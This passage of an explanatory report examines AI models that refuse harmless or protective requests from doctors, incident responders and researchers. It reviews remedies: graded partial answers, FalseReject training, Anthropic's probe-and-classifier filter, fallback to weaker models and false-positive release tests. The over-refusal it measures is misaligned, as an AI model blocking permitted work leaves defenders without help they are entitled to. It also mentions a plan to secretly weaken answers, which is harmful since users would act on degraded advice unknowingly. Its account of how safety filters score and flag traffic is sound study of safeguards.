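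With a verified responder, the model could also help interpret test results, adjust treatment for the likely agent, judge how long contamination will last, and consider whether someone has altered the agent to resist treatment. It would still leave out how to make or release the agent.

Most of that full answer can be given without verifying the user. Treatment doses are in medical references, and withholding them from an unverified doctor would be a smaller version of the flat refusal. The question about an altered agent is different, because Fink's committee singled out experiments that make treatments ineffective as needing review.

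A good partial answer should therefore stop where the information starts to help an attacker. That point may come well after the answer becomes specific. In the study by Uppaal and colleagues, the grader rated concrete help with a safer task as unsafe much less often than general discussion of a risky one, which is consistent with this.

Partial answers are less useful to more specialised defenders. An incident responder may be able to contain malware from a summary of what it does, but might need much more detail to recover the files it encrypted. An antitoxin researcher already knows the general principles of protein design and needs the design itself. If the model can't safely provide that to a stranger, the researcher still needs verified access. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related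 work".

Researchers could test graded answers like these. Uppaal and colleagues mention Health-ORSC-Bench, a healthcare test that distinguishes safety education, partial answers and full answers. A similar test with questions from emergency departments and poison centres would provide some of the missing evidence on chemical and radiological protection.

### Training on questions that models wrongly refuse

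Developers can also train models on harmless questions that sound harmful. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents about 16,000 of these questions in 44 categories. One AI model wrote the questions and another judged whether they were harmless. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test group had refused.

The training answers distinguish the safe and unsafe readings of the question, answer the safe one in detail, explain the concern about the unsafe one, and end with a short summary and a caution. These answers resemble safe completions, but the model learns to write them by imitating examples rather than by being rewarded.

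Zhang and colleagues trained five small models on about one of these questions for every nine ordinary examples. The table shows results for the largest, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Ordinary training only | With *FalseReject* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions from the same collection, answered at least in part | 57.4% | 98.8% |
| Harmless questions from another team's test, answered at least in part | 44.6% | 64.7% |
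| Harmful requests handled safely (Sorry-Bench) | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 52.2% | 54.0% |

The gain was about half as large on the other team's questions, so some of it probably came from learning the style of this collection. The scores also count a safe partial answer as a success, and that is the kind of answer the model was trained to give. A score of 98.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that nearly every user would get everything they asked for.

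The method had a different effect on models trained to reason step by step. Without the added questions, the 8-billion-parameter version answered 97 percent of the harmless requests but handled only 33 percent of the harmful ones safely. With the added questions, it handled 98 percent of the harmful requests safely and still answered the harmless ones. The method can therefore reduce unsafe answers in one model and unnecessary refusals in another.

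Zhang and colleagues did not report results for protective requests. A developer could apply their method to questions from working defenders, such as those in the student competition, if experts first decided which answers were safe. But this would change only the model's own refusals, not a provider's filters.

### A cheap screen and a slower reviewer

To reduce blocks by filters, a provider needs a more accurate filter. A large classifier is usually more accurate than a small one, but running it on every message takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's two-stage filter avoids most of that computation by running the larger classifier only on exchanges that a lightweight screen flags as suspicious.

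*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives details of the version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The screen, called a probe, reuses signals that the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run. For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the filter combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

During a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the complete filter would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 percent of what the probe flagged. This matters to scientists because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

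The two stages mainly saved computing power. An early two-stage version had almost the same refusal rate as a single large classifier but used less than a fifth as much computing power. The savings could still help defenders if the provider used them to run a better reviewer. A reviewer that analysed the science might also catch more attackers, since agents that did so in *BioSecBench-Refusal* sometimes found threats that simpler filters had missed.

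Anthropic's first stage checks for attempts to get around the safeguards, while OpenAI's checks for sensitive subjects, so it probably sends far more ordinary biology questions to the reviewer.

Neither company has published how many protective requests its second stage allows after the first stage flags them. The second stage can correct the first when it misreads a request, but it can't identify who sent the request.

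### A weaker model instead of a refusal

When a filter blocks a request, a weaker model can answer instead. For example, Opus 5 answers biology requests that are blocked for Fable 5. Blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic uses the same design for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

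OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI expected the extra blocking to inconvenience honest users, so it let them manually retry a prompt on a less capable model.

Falling back to a weaker model works best when that model can do the defender's task but would add little to an attacker's abilities. A question about how a rapid test works meets both conditions. But the limited ability that makes the weaker model safer to offer to strangers may also make it little use to a researcher working on a difficult antitoxin design.

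Parts of Anthropic's system could cause trouble in an emergency. The filter checks uploaded files and search results as well as the user's messages, so hostile code in a log could trigger it even if the responder's question was harmless. The conversation then stays on the weaker model, and switching back may trigger the filter again because the original material is still in the conversation. A hospital that reaches the model through its own software gets no automatic fallback unless a developer has set one up. The weaker model also has filters, and Hugging Face found that Opus refused to help with some of its investigation.

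Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. As of September 2026, it said its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, which implies a higher rate for cybersecurity.

The notice is valuable in itself. Fortune (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's original plan to weaken Fable 5's answers about advanced AI development without telling the user. A secretly weakened answer could be worse than a refusal for a doctor or an incident responder, who might act on it instead of looking for a better source.

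Anthropic's reported 85 percent fall in biology fallbacks measures only how often the model switched to a substitute. There appears to be no published test of how well the substitute's answers serve defenders. Researchers could run one by giving both models the same protective tasks and asking experts to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### False-positive rates as a release test

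Developers could also set a maximum false-positive rate for protective requests and test against it before releasing a model or changing a filter. In June 2026, the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed part of what this would require. Its paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including false-positive rates on benign prompts and separate results for each category of biological risk. It also recommends a separate report for each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

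The report's summary gives no over-refusal measurements of its own and doesn't propose a maximum rate. Its recommendation concerns benign prompts in general, so defenders would still need a separate rate.

Tying a release to such a benchmark has a partial precedent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's framework, which bases a threshold on benign and restricted questions about biology and chemistry that xAI developed with SecureBio. A company with a question set like this could also limit how many of the benign questions its model refuses, with very little extra work.

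The test would need enough prompts for each kind of protective work. If a filter blocked none of 59 independent prompts, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the true blocking rate was below 5 percent. To show that it was below 2 percent, the filter would have to block none of 149. BioTIER has only six prompts on each protective subject, so it would need many more.

The developer should run the test with all filters on and report full answers, partial answers, fallbacks and refusals separately. Otherwise the developer could pass by replacing refusals with vague advice. It should also repeat the test after release, because SecureBio has found that scores can change from one day to the next as companies adjust their safeguards.

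The strongest argument against a fixed limit is that it can delay a model's release. A strict limit would have kept Fable 5 from programmers and many other users until Anthropic had a more precise biology filter, or it might have pushed the company to loosen its existing filter before it was safe.

A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem. The limit could cover only work the company's policy already allows, such as incident response. A fallback answer could count as a pass if experts judged it good enough for the task. Anthropic could then have released Fable 5 on time if Opus 4.8 answered the blocked protective questions well. For dual-use work such as antitoxin design, the company would publish its block rate without having to meet a limit.
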